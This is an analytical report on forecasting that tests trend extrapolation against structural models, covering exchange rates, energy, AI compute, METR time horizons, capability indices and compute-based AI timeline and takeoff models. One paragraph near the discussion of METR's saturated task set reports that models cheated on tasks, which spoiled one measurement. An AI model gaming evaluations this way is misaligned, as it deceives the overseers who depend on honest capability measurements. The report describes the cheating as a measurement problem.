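Structure may help more at long horizons. In *Monetary Policy and the Predictability of Nominal Exchange Rates*, Eichenbaum, Johannsen and Rebelo (2017) found that in countries whose central banks set interest rates by a fairly stable rule, the exchange rate adjusted for price levels was strongly correlated with changes in the ordinary exchange rate more than two years later. The correlation grew with the horizon.

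### A true model that loses

Suppose an industry grows by 6 percent in years of high investment and 4 percent in years of low investment, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. High- and low-investment years have been equally common, but everybody knows that a new government programme will keep investment high for the next ten years.

One forecaster ignores investment and extends average growth. The other has the correct model and estimates the effect of investment as half the gap between average growth in high years and in low years. Both forecast total growth over the decade, the sum of ten yearly rates. With n years of past data, their expected squared errors are

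trend line: 10² · 1² + 10² · 3²/n + 10 · 3²

true model: 10² · 3²/n + 10² · 3²/n + 10 · 3²

The last two terms, which come from error in estimating average growth and from ten years of future shocks, are the same in both lines. The first term differs because the trend line omits the programme's effect of one point a year for ten years, and a longer record does not reduce that error. The true model includes the effect, but its size has to be estimated, and the error in that estimate shrinks as data accumulate.

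| Years of past data | Typical error of the trend line, points | Typical error of the true model, points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.4 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| 16 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| 36 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

The true model starts to forecast better than the trend line after nine years. If investment added or subtracted only half a point, this would take 36 years, longer than the record of many technologies. A bigger programme would not change these times, because doubling the change in investment doubles both the effect that the trend line misses and the true model's error in estimating it.

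The example also assumes that the forecaster knows future investment. If the forecaster had perfect parameters but wrongly expected investment to stay low, the model would underestimate the decade's growth by 20 points, not counting random shocks. The trend line would underestimate it by 10.

A modeller can avoid much of the estimation error by taking parameters from engineering data or experiments, or by not estimating them at all. Green and Armstrong describe a test on American presidential elections in which Andreas Graefe pooled the 27 causal variables from nine statistical models and gave them equal weights. The resulting forecasts had 48 percent less error than those of the typical original model, so including more causes helped once nobody had to estimate a separate weight for each.

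### When a policy or constraint changes

A trend line cannot reflect a new law or a physical limit until the effect appears in the data. A model that includes the right cause can reflect the change at once, but only if the forecaster enters it into the model.

Suppose demand for a fuel moves halfway towards its long-run level of 100 each year. An efficiency standard then lowers that level to 80. The table compares one-year-ahead forecasts, each starting from the latest actual demand.

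| Year | Demand | No-change forecast | Model with the old level | Model with the new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 81.3 |

The model with the new level is exactly right. The model with the old level is 10 units too high every year because it predicts a recovery in demand. The error of the no-change forecast, by contrast, halves each year. Econometricians regard such unnoticed shifts as a main reason naive forecasts so often beat economic models. The EIA's energy projections since 2005, which leave out future laws, show a similar pattern.

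Structural models are therefore most likely to help when forecasters know about a change in advance and have independent evidence of its effect. Walmart's promotions meet both conditions. The aircraft modellers came close to meeting them, because the manufacturer could tell them about the leasing companies.

### Measuring what a model adds

A model can lose to a trend line and still contain useful information. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, tested for this with a regression of outcomes on two competing forecasts. They compared a structural model of the American economy with purely statistical ones, using only forecasts that drew on no later information. In the present case the regression would be

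actual change = a + b · (change forecast by the model) + c · (change forecast by the trend line) + error

If b is clearly different from zero, the structural model contains information that the trend line lacks. The regression uses changes because the levels of two rising series will look related even if the forecast was poor.

A model can have a positive weight b but a negative skill score. If a model predicts the direction of every change correctly but makes each change three times its actual size, its skill score against no change is −3 and its b is one third. Dividing its predicted changes by three would make its forecasts perfect.

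A simpler test is to average the two forecasts and see whether the error falls. If neither forecast is biased, their typical errors are s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the average has an expected squared error of

(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρ · s₁ · s₂) / 4

Suppose a trend line has a typical error of 10 and a structural model has a typical error of 12. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error to 7.8. If the correlation is 0.9, the average has an error of 10.7, so the trend line alone is the better choice. Averaging beats the trend line only when the correlation is below 0.65.

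Averaging forecasts has a good record in the competitions. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' main results paper, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, and the M5 winner averaged six models for each series. Averaging would not have helped in the 1979 energy comparison, because FOSSIL2 and the straight line were both too high. Their average, 117 quads, was slightly worse than the line alone. Meese and Rogoff found that some pairs of forecasts beat a forecast of no change when combined, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate, which suggests that the successes were luck.

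The regression needs many outcomes, and the next table shows how many would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the model's contribution at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Share of the variation left unexplained by the trend line that the model explains | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| Half | about 14 |
| A quarter | about 30 |
| A tenth | about 77 |

Long-range forecasters rarely have many separate periods on which to test their forecasts. Someone who made a ten-year forecast every year from 1980 to 2015 would have 36 forecasts, but they would cover only four separate decades. Thirty separate decades would take three centuries. *Was it Real?*, a follow-up to the exchange rate studies, uses a test that remains valid when forecast periods overlap. Such a test prevents false confidence, but the forecaster still has only four separate decades of evidence.

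Adding technologies or places helps less than adding independent cases would, because the same events affect many of them. If every pair of forecast errors has correlation ρ, n forecasts measure the average error only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, six technologies are equivalent to 1.7 independent cases, and a hundred to just under two. The Covid-19 forecasts for different states had the same problem.

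The test is also harder when the two forecasts are similar. A regression could hardly assign separate weights to the published energy forecasts and Sterman's three-parameter imitation of them. Forecasters could collect outcomes faster by scoring models one or two years ahead, but over such short periods a growth curve with a ceiling looks almost the same as one without.

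## AI compute and benchmark trends: how well extrapolation has done

Forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner than forecasts about energy or oil. Some of the standard measures of AI double several times in two years, so we can already score forecasts from early 2025. Most of those forecasts extend one of four trends: training compute and AI chip sales, which measure what goes into AI development, and METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measure what the resulting systems can do.

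### Training compute and chips

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of C against the model's release date.

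In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Extrapolating that trend would have greatly overestimated later growth. Outside estimates put training compute at roughly 2 × 10²³ operations for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from 2023. That is a hundredfold rise in about 65 months, while doubling every 3.4 months would have given a rise of more than 500,000-fold. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites a later estimate of about nine months per doubling. That rate gives a 150-fold rise over the same period, but the estimate was based on several more years of data. The trend is also becoming harder to check, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.

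The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Extending the 2023 rate over the two and a half years to mid-2026 would have predicted 88-fold growth. Growth at the estimated rate was about tenfold, so the forecast would have been nearly nine times too high.

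### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest took a second and the longest about 30 hours. Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted the tasks. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

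odds of success = (H/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and H and β are the values that best fit the model's results. When t equals H, the odds of success are even, so H is the 50 percent time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, H was 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The odds are then 59/t, with t in minutes, so the model should complete about one in five tasks that take a person four hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI spends on it.

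The team then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of H against release date. The horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95 percent range of 171 to 249 days. A fit to only the models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 104 days.

### A forecast from early 2025 to September 2026

With a doubling time of D days, the forecast for a date Δ days ahead is

H = H₀ · 2^(Δ/D)

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, 554 days before 1 September 2026. At the long-run doubling time of 212 days, 59 minutes would grow over that period to 59 × 2^(554/212) = 361 minutes, or about six hours.

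METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, so the six-hour forecast was too low by a factor of six to seven. The next table adds two earlier measurements and the forecast from the 104-day doubling time.

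| Model and date | Forecast, doubling every 212 days | Forecast, doubling every 104 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), May 2026 | 4.1 hours | 18 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.0 hours | 39 hours | About 40 hours |

The faster line was almost exactly right, but nobody had a good reason to trust it in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues considered the 2024 data too thin to extrapolate, and they collected results for older models to get a steadier trend. Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs also favours a long record, because it assumes that the underlying rate never changes. The rate did change, and five of the six years of data behind the long-run line came from a slower period. The published range of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time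 covered uncertainty about the past rate but not the possibility that the rate would change. The doubling time since then has been about 104 days.

Measurement error probably can't explain the miss. METR has changed its tasks since 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even if the latest horizon were 2.3 times too high and the starting value were correct, the true horizon would be 17 hours, nearly three times the forecast.

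Some of the 104-day line's success may still be luck. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many of the 2024 models had horizons in or near the easier range, which would have made the trend look faster than the underlying progress. The horizon then kept doubling at the same rate in the harder range, which nobody could have predicted from the 2024 line.

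Kwa and colleagues also projected that the horizon would reach one work month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching that from 40 hours takes about two more doublings. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, which Faisal reports, the horizon would reach one work month in spring 2027. Even if growth immediately returned to the old rate, it would do so in late 2027, about a year before the projected range begins.

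### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once the best models score near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using more than three dozen benchmarks and at least four scores per model. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

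In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release. Reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024, are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for a similar line through the earlier kind of model.

In a simple hindcast, a line fitted to Epoch's scores for only the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 in August 2025 has the same slope, 14 points a year.

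| Model | Date | Forecast | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 167.9 | 174 | −6 |

For ten months, every new record was within 2.3 points (about two months of progress) of a line based on six models. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch introduced the index only in October 2025 and recalculates old scores as it adds data. The last score, reported in the *Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, was about five months ahead of the line. It was also at the upper edge of the 90 percent range (164 to 174) that Epoch's September fit gives for early November.

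One score at the edge of a range is weak evidence that the slope has changed again, but there is a possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

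### When capabilities sped up

Extending the 6-point line to November 2026 gives a score of 146, 28 points too low. A forecaster therefore needed to notice the acceleration in 2024, and its date is uncertain. Epoch AI first dated it to April 2024, with scores growing about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon started growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

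The earlier slope depends on where the data start and how analysts divide the models. Epoch got 8 points a year when it used data going back to December 2021, which it calls highly uncertain, and split the models at a date. It got 6 when it started with GPT-4 in March 2023 and split the models into reasoning and non-reasoning. The second split makes the change look sharper because the record-setters among non-reasoning models include several that came out after the first reasoning models and scored lower than they did.

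Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, because they arrived at roughly the same time. This is plausible, since reasoning models scored above the old trend line from the start. But the estimated date of the acceleration, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the estimate is a little early or something else also contributed.

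Growth in chip sales slowed over roughly the same years that capabilities sped up. A forecaster who expected capabilities to follow chip sales at a fixed ratio would have predicted a slowdown, even with perfect knowledge of future sales. Better training methods and using more computing power per answer can change that ratio. To include better methods, forecasters often use effective compute, which counts these improvements as extra computing power.

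Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. For the same models, the ECI score rises 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. The straight line on Epoch's chart is therefore not evidence of slower progress than METR's exponential curve shows.

### Forecasts for particular benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. The simplest predicted a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the score. For their final forecasts they chose one of these two-step methods:

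1. Fit a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings against release date. Elo comes from chess, and here it reflects which of two models' answers users prefer.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores against Elo.
3. Extend the line to a future date and read the score off the curve.

In hindcasts on 38 models, the chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points when it used the release date and 19.7 when it used training compute instead. The best method, with an error of 8.2 points, also started from the date. Compute was slightly better only for predicting scores directly, with an error of 11.9 points against 12.5. Similarly, for experience curves, knowing cumulative production added little to knowing the year. Compute measures only the size of training runs, while a release date also reflects better AI methods.

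In February 2025 they forecast January 2026 scores on two tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, and Cybench of hacking exercises. The outcomes below are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast, percent | Outcome, percent | Error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
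| SWE-bench Verified, best available set-up | 87 | 81 | +6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple set-up | 54 | 74 | −20 |
| Cybench, best available set-up | 66 | about 82 | −16 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 62 percent when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, so their figure of 87 percent was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been. The best score had reached about 75 percent by August 2025, according to a comment under the forum user tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Their forecast for simple set-ups was much worse. It implied that elaborate tools and prompts would still add 33 points in 2026, but they added about 7, because newer models needed less help. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out reasoning models.

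Their third test was RE-Bench, which consists of machine learning research problems. They expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95 percent range from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of nearly eight years fairly reflects how little data they had, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

A more recent forecast proved too low within months. The *Think Fast* study used data from 2019 to April 2026 to project the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Models had therefore reached the 2028 level more than a year early, and may have reached the end-of-decade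 level more than three years early. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test.

### Experts and superforecasters

People have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, even though they can take account of news that a trend line leaves out. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to be 12.7 percent, and it was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1 percent, and the best score was 67.5 percent.

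The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, collecting forecasts from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute scored the short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts.

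| Outcome | Superforecasters, percent | Experts, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH by June 2025 | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU by June 2025 | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY by June 2025 | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

A common measure of error for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. On these four questions, the superforecasters scored 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

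Trend extrapolation would have done better on at least one of these. The record on MMLU rose from 44 percent in 2020 to 67.5 percent in early 2022. A straight line through those scores passes 100 percent before the end of 2024. A score above 100 percent is impossible, but the line correctly suggests that models would nearly solve the test by mid-2025.

The outcomes of these four questions are strongly correlated, since faster general progress pushed them all in the same direction. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. The results show that both groups underestimated AI progress in one period, but they are weak evidence that experts are generally better at forecasting it.

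### Tasks too short for the newest models

METR has had trouble measuring the latest points on its trend line, which makes extrapolating from it less reliable. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

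The equation for the odds of success shows why the range is so wide. Suppose β is 1 and a model's horizon is estimated from only five tasks of 16 hours each. Solving two of them gives odds of 2 to 3 and a horizon of 10.7 hours, while solving three gives odds of 3 to 2 and a horizon of 24 hours, so a single extra success more than doubles the estimate. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, but when a model solves nearly all of those, they add little information about its limit.

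METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Some analysts therefore leave out the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, omits every model above that limit and then extends the trend line to a work year of 2,000 hours, seven doublings beyond the longest horizon in its data.

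Models can also cheat on the tasks, and Metavert reports that this prevented METR from producing a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Reviewers have to decide whether each suspicious run counts as a success, a failure or neither, and their decisions affect the result more when it depends on only a few long tasks.

The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, so the 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra is more credible than it would have been on the old set. But if the new tasks are easier or harder for AI than old ones of the same length, the change of tasks also affected the size of the rise since May.

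METR fits an exponential because it describes the data better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not slowed, so the data can't determine a ceiling, just as early oil production data couldn't. The exponential's good fit therefore can't be used to predict when growth will stop.

### From a score to an effect in the world

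Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

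The gap can be large even in technical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons at 80 percent success with internal data from two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap is probably because METR mostly times people who are new to the task, while a company's employees know its code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If the internal figures use employees' times, this difference alone could explain much of the 33-fold gap.

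A constant gap would delay the arrival of a given ability without changing the trend. If real work is F times harder than the benchmark in this sense, the delay is

delay = D · log₂ F

With F at 33, that is five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace and nearly three years at the old one. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued that a tenfold error would shift their dates by about two years. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend. If the gap keeps growing, the formula underestimates the delay, and benchmark trends will become a worse guide to work inside companies.

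The record supports using a trend line to forecast the same measure about a year ahead, with a wide range in case the slope changes. The ECI line did this well, while METR's long-run line got the direction right but predicted slower progress than occurred. Neither line can be used to predict when a social effect such as widespread job losses will occur, because that also depends on what AI costs to run, how quickly firms reorganise their work, what regulators allow and how much responsibility customers will give a machine. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes its dates for a work week or a work year as extrapolations of a benchmark, and says they cannot be used to predict when buyers will leave their software suppliers.

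## AI forecasts built on compute and economic growth

Benchmark trends give no date at which AI could do most human work, because nobody knows what score that would take. Three models estimate the date another way, by asking how much computing power a developer would need to train such a system and when anyone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra published the first in 2020, Tom Davidson the second in 2023, and Epoch AI the third, called GATE, in 2025. All three measure progress in effective compute:

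effective compute = spending on a training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute both double. None of the three is a system dynamics model, but Davidson's model and GATE contain feedback loops.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasts when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough, and made six guesses about how much. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists the median of each guess and the weight she gave it.

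| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15 |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 |
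| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20 |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10 |

"Experience per lesson" is the amount of data a model needs before it can tell whether a change has improved its performance. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent of her probability to all six guesses being too low.

She then projected what developers could afford. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency every two to three years.

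A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gives a date of about 2044. Cotra's figures imply 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025, or 4 × 10²⁶ for $1 billion. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, it has improved fourfold since 2020, which raises the total to 1.6 × 10²⁷ effective operations. Effective compute then grows by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or about 2.5-fold a year, and takes another 19 years to reach 3 × 10³⁴.

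Combining all the anchors gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. The calculation has no feedback loop in which better AI raises spending or speeds up research. The model compares an extrapolated trend with an estimated threshold, much as Hubbert compared oil production with an estimated total.

### Davidson's takeoff model

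*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) announces a model of how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of human cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives best guesses of 10³² operations to train AI that reaches the first threshold and 10³⁶ to train AI that reaches the second, both with 2020 algorithms.

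There is little evidence for the ten-thousandfold gap between these figures. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that the gap might equal two more jumps of that size, or a factor of roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100. He considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

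The model then simulates the economy in steps:

1. It multiplies spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of tasks AI could automate.
3. It adds AI labour to human labour in software research, chip research and the wider economy.
4. It uses the results to update algorithms, chips and spending for the next step.

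Step 3 contains three reinforcing loops. AI improves algorithms, improves chips, and raises world output, which pays for larger training runs. Human investment also speeds up once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks, but Davidson set that threshold and the later growth rates by hand.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about twelve years without AI's help and five years with it. He also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. In those, the median time for this transition was 2.9 years, and the median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive before 2030.

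### GATE

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) estimates the required training compute in the same way as Cotra's model and, like Davidson's, divides research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. How quickly software improves depends on the share of tasks automated and the amounts of computing power used to run AI workers and to run experiments.

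Davidson's model and GATE differ mainly in how investment grows. Davidson calls his treatment of it "hacky", because he assumes growth rates without modelling anyone's reasons to invest. GATE calculates investment from the expected benefits of investing and includes costs for expanding too fast. Epoch AI describes GATE as an integrated assessment model, the same type of model that was used to project solar power. GATE projects investment, automation, computing power and economic growth over time under settings the user chooses.

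### When research feedback speeds up growth

Whether automated research leads to faster and faster progress depends on two parameters. If A is the quality of software and L is research effort, then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves.

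If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ − β is 0.25, a tenfold gain in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. If λ − β is −0.1, the same gain multiplies it by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.8, so progress continues but slows down.

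The difference becomes large within a few years. Suppose software is doubling in quality once a year when AI takes over the research. If growth continued at that rate, quality would improve 55-fold in 5.8 years. With λ − β at −0.1, it would improve about 29-fold in the same period. With λ − β at 0.25, the equation gives infinite quality at about 5.8 years, so some limit outside the equation would have to slow growth before then.

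Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. If the ratio is above 1, the loop speeds up. Davidson estimated a ratio of 1.25 for software. If λ is 1, β is 0.8, and a tenfold gain in software multiplies the growth rate by 1.6. He estimated a ratio of about 5 for chips, but that loop takes effect more slowly because companies have to build factories.

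The software estimate is uncertain because nobody has measured research input well. Davidson calls his figure for its growth "shaky". *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which reruns the model with newer data, keeps the ratio at 1.25 and says that Epoch AI's research supports values in that range. But Crox also adopts Epoch AI's finding that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is much faster than Davidson assumed. To make the two figures compatible, Crox had to assume that research input grows 2.4-fold a year. Other assumptions would give other ratios:

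| Yearly growth in research input | Implied λ/β | Change in growth rate after a tenfold gain in software, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | × 4.3 |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | × 2.3 |
| 2.4-fold | 1.25 | × 1.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | × 0.5 |

The plausible range includes both runaway growth and a slowdown. Research staff have probably grown less than threefold a year, which points to a ratio above 1. Computing power for experiments has grown faster than staff, so counting it as research input lowers the ratio.

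### Scarce compute for experiments

AI can supply more researchers, but they still need chips to test their ideas. One way to model this is to replace L with L^a · E^(1−a), where E is computing power for experiments and a is the share of progress that depends on labour. If E stays fixed while L grows with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(aλ − β). With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, growth speeds up only if a is above 0.8. If labour and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5), a tenfold gain in software halves the growth rate.

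Better algorithms may also let researchers train the test models in their experiments with fewer operations. If that saving applied to every experiment, the effective amount of E would grow with A and the full loop would return. The saving helps less if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, where each experiment uses a large share of the available chips.

Davidson's report assumes a stronger bottleneck, in which plenty of one input cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks speeds up research by a factor of two to eight, even with unlimited AI workers. The exponent of 3 is a best guess based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant.

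*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) separates training compute from experiment compute and concludes that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, the horizon would take twice as long to double. The evidence is that OpenAI's total research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. But as with experience curves, steady growth in both can't show that one caused the other.

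### Cotra's inputs against later data

Nobody can check yet how much computing power transformative AI needs, but Cotra's projections of affordable compute are old enough to score.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Operations per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | Nearly 10¹⁸ |
| Yearly growth in operations per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold |
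| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 3-fold |

If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the spending forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5. That was closer than the superforecasters came in the 2022 tournament described earlier, even though they had two more years of data. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was too low by a factor of about 11.

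Cotra revised her own figure for operations per dollar in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She had based it on an older chip, on rental prices that large companies don't pay, and on too low an estimate of how much of a chip's capacity developers use. Correcting all three raised the figure nearly tenfold.

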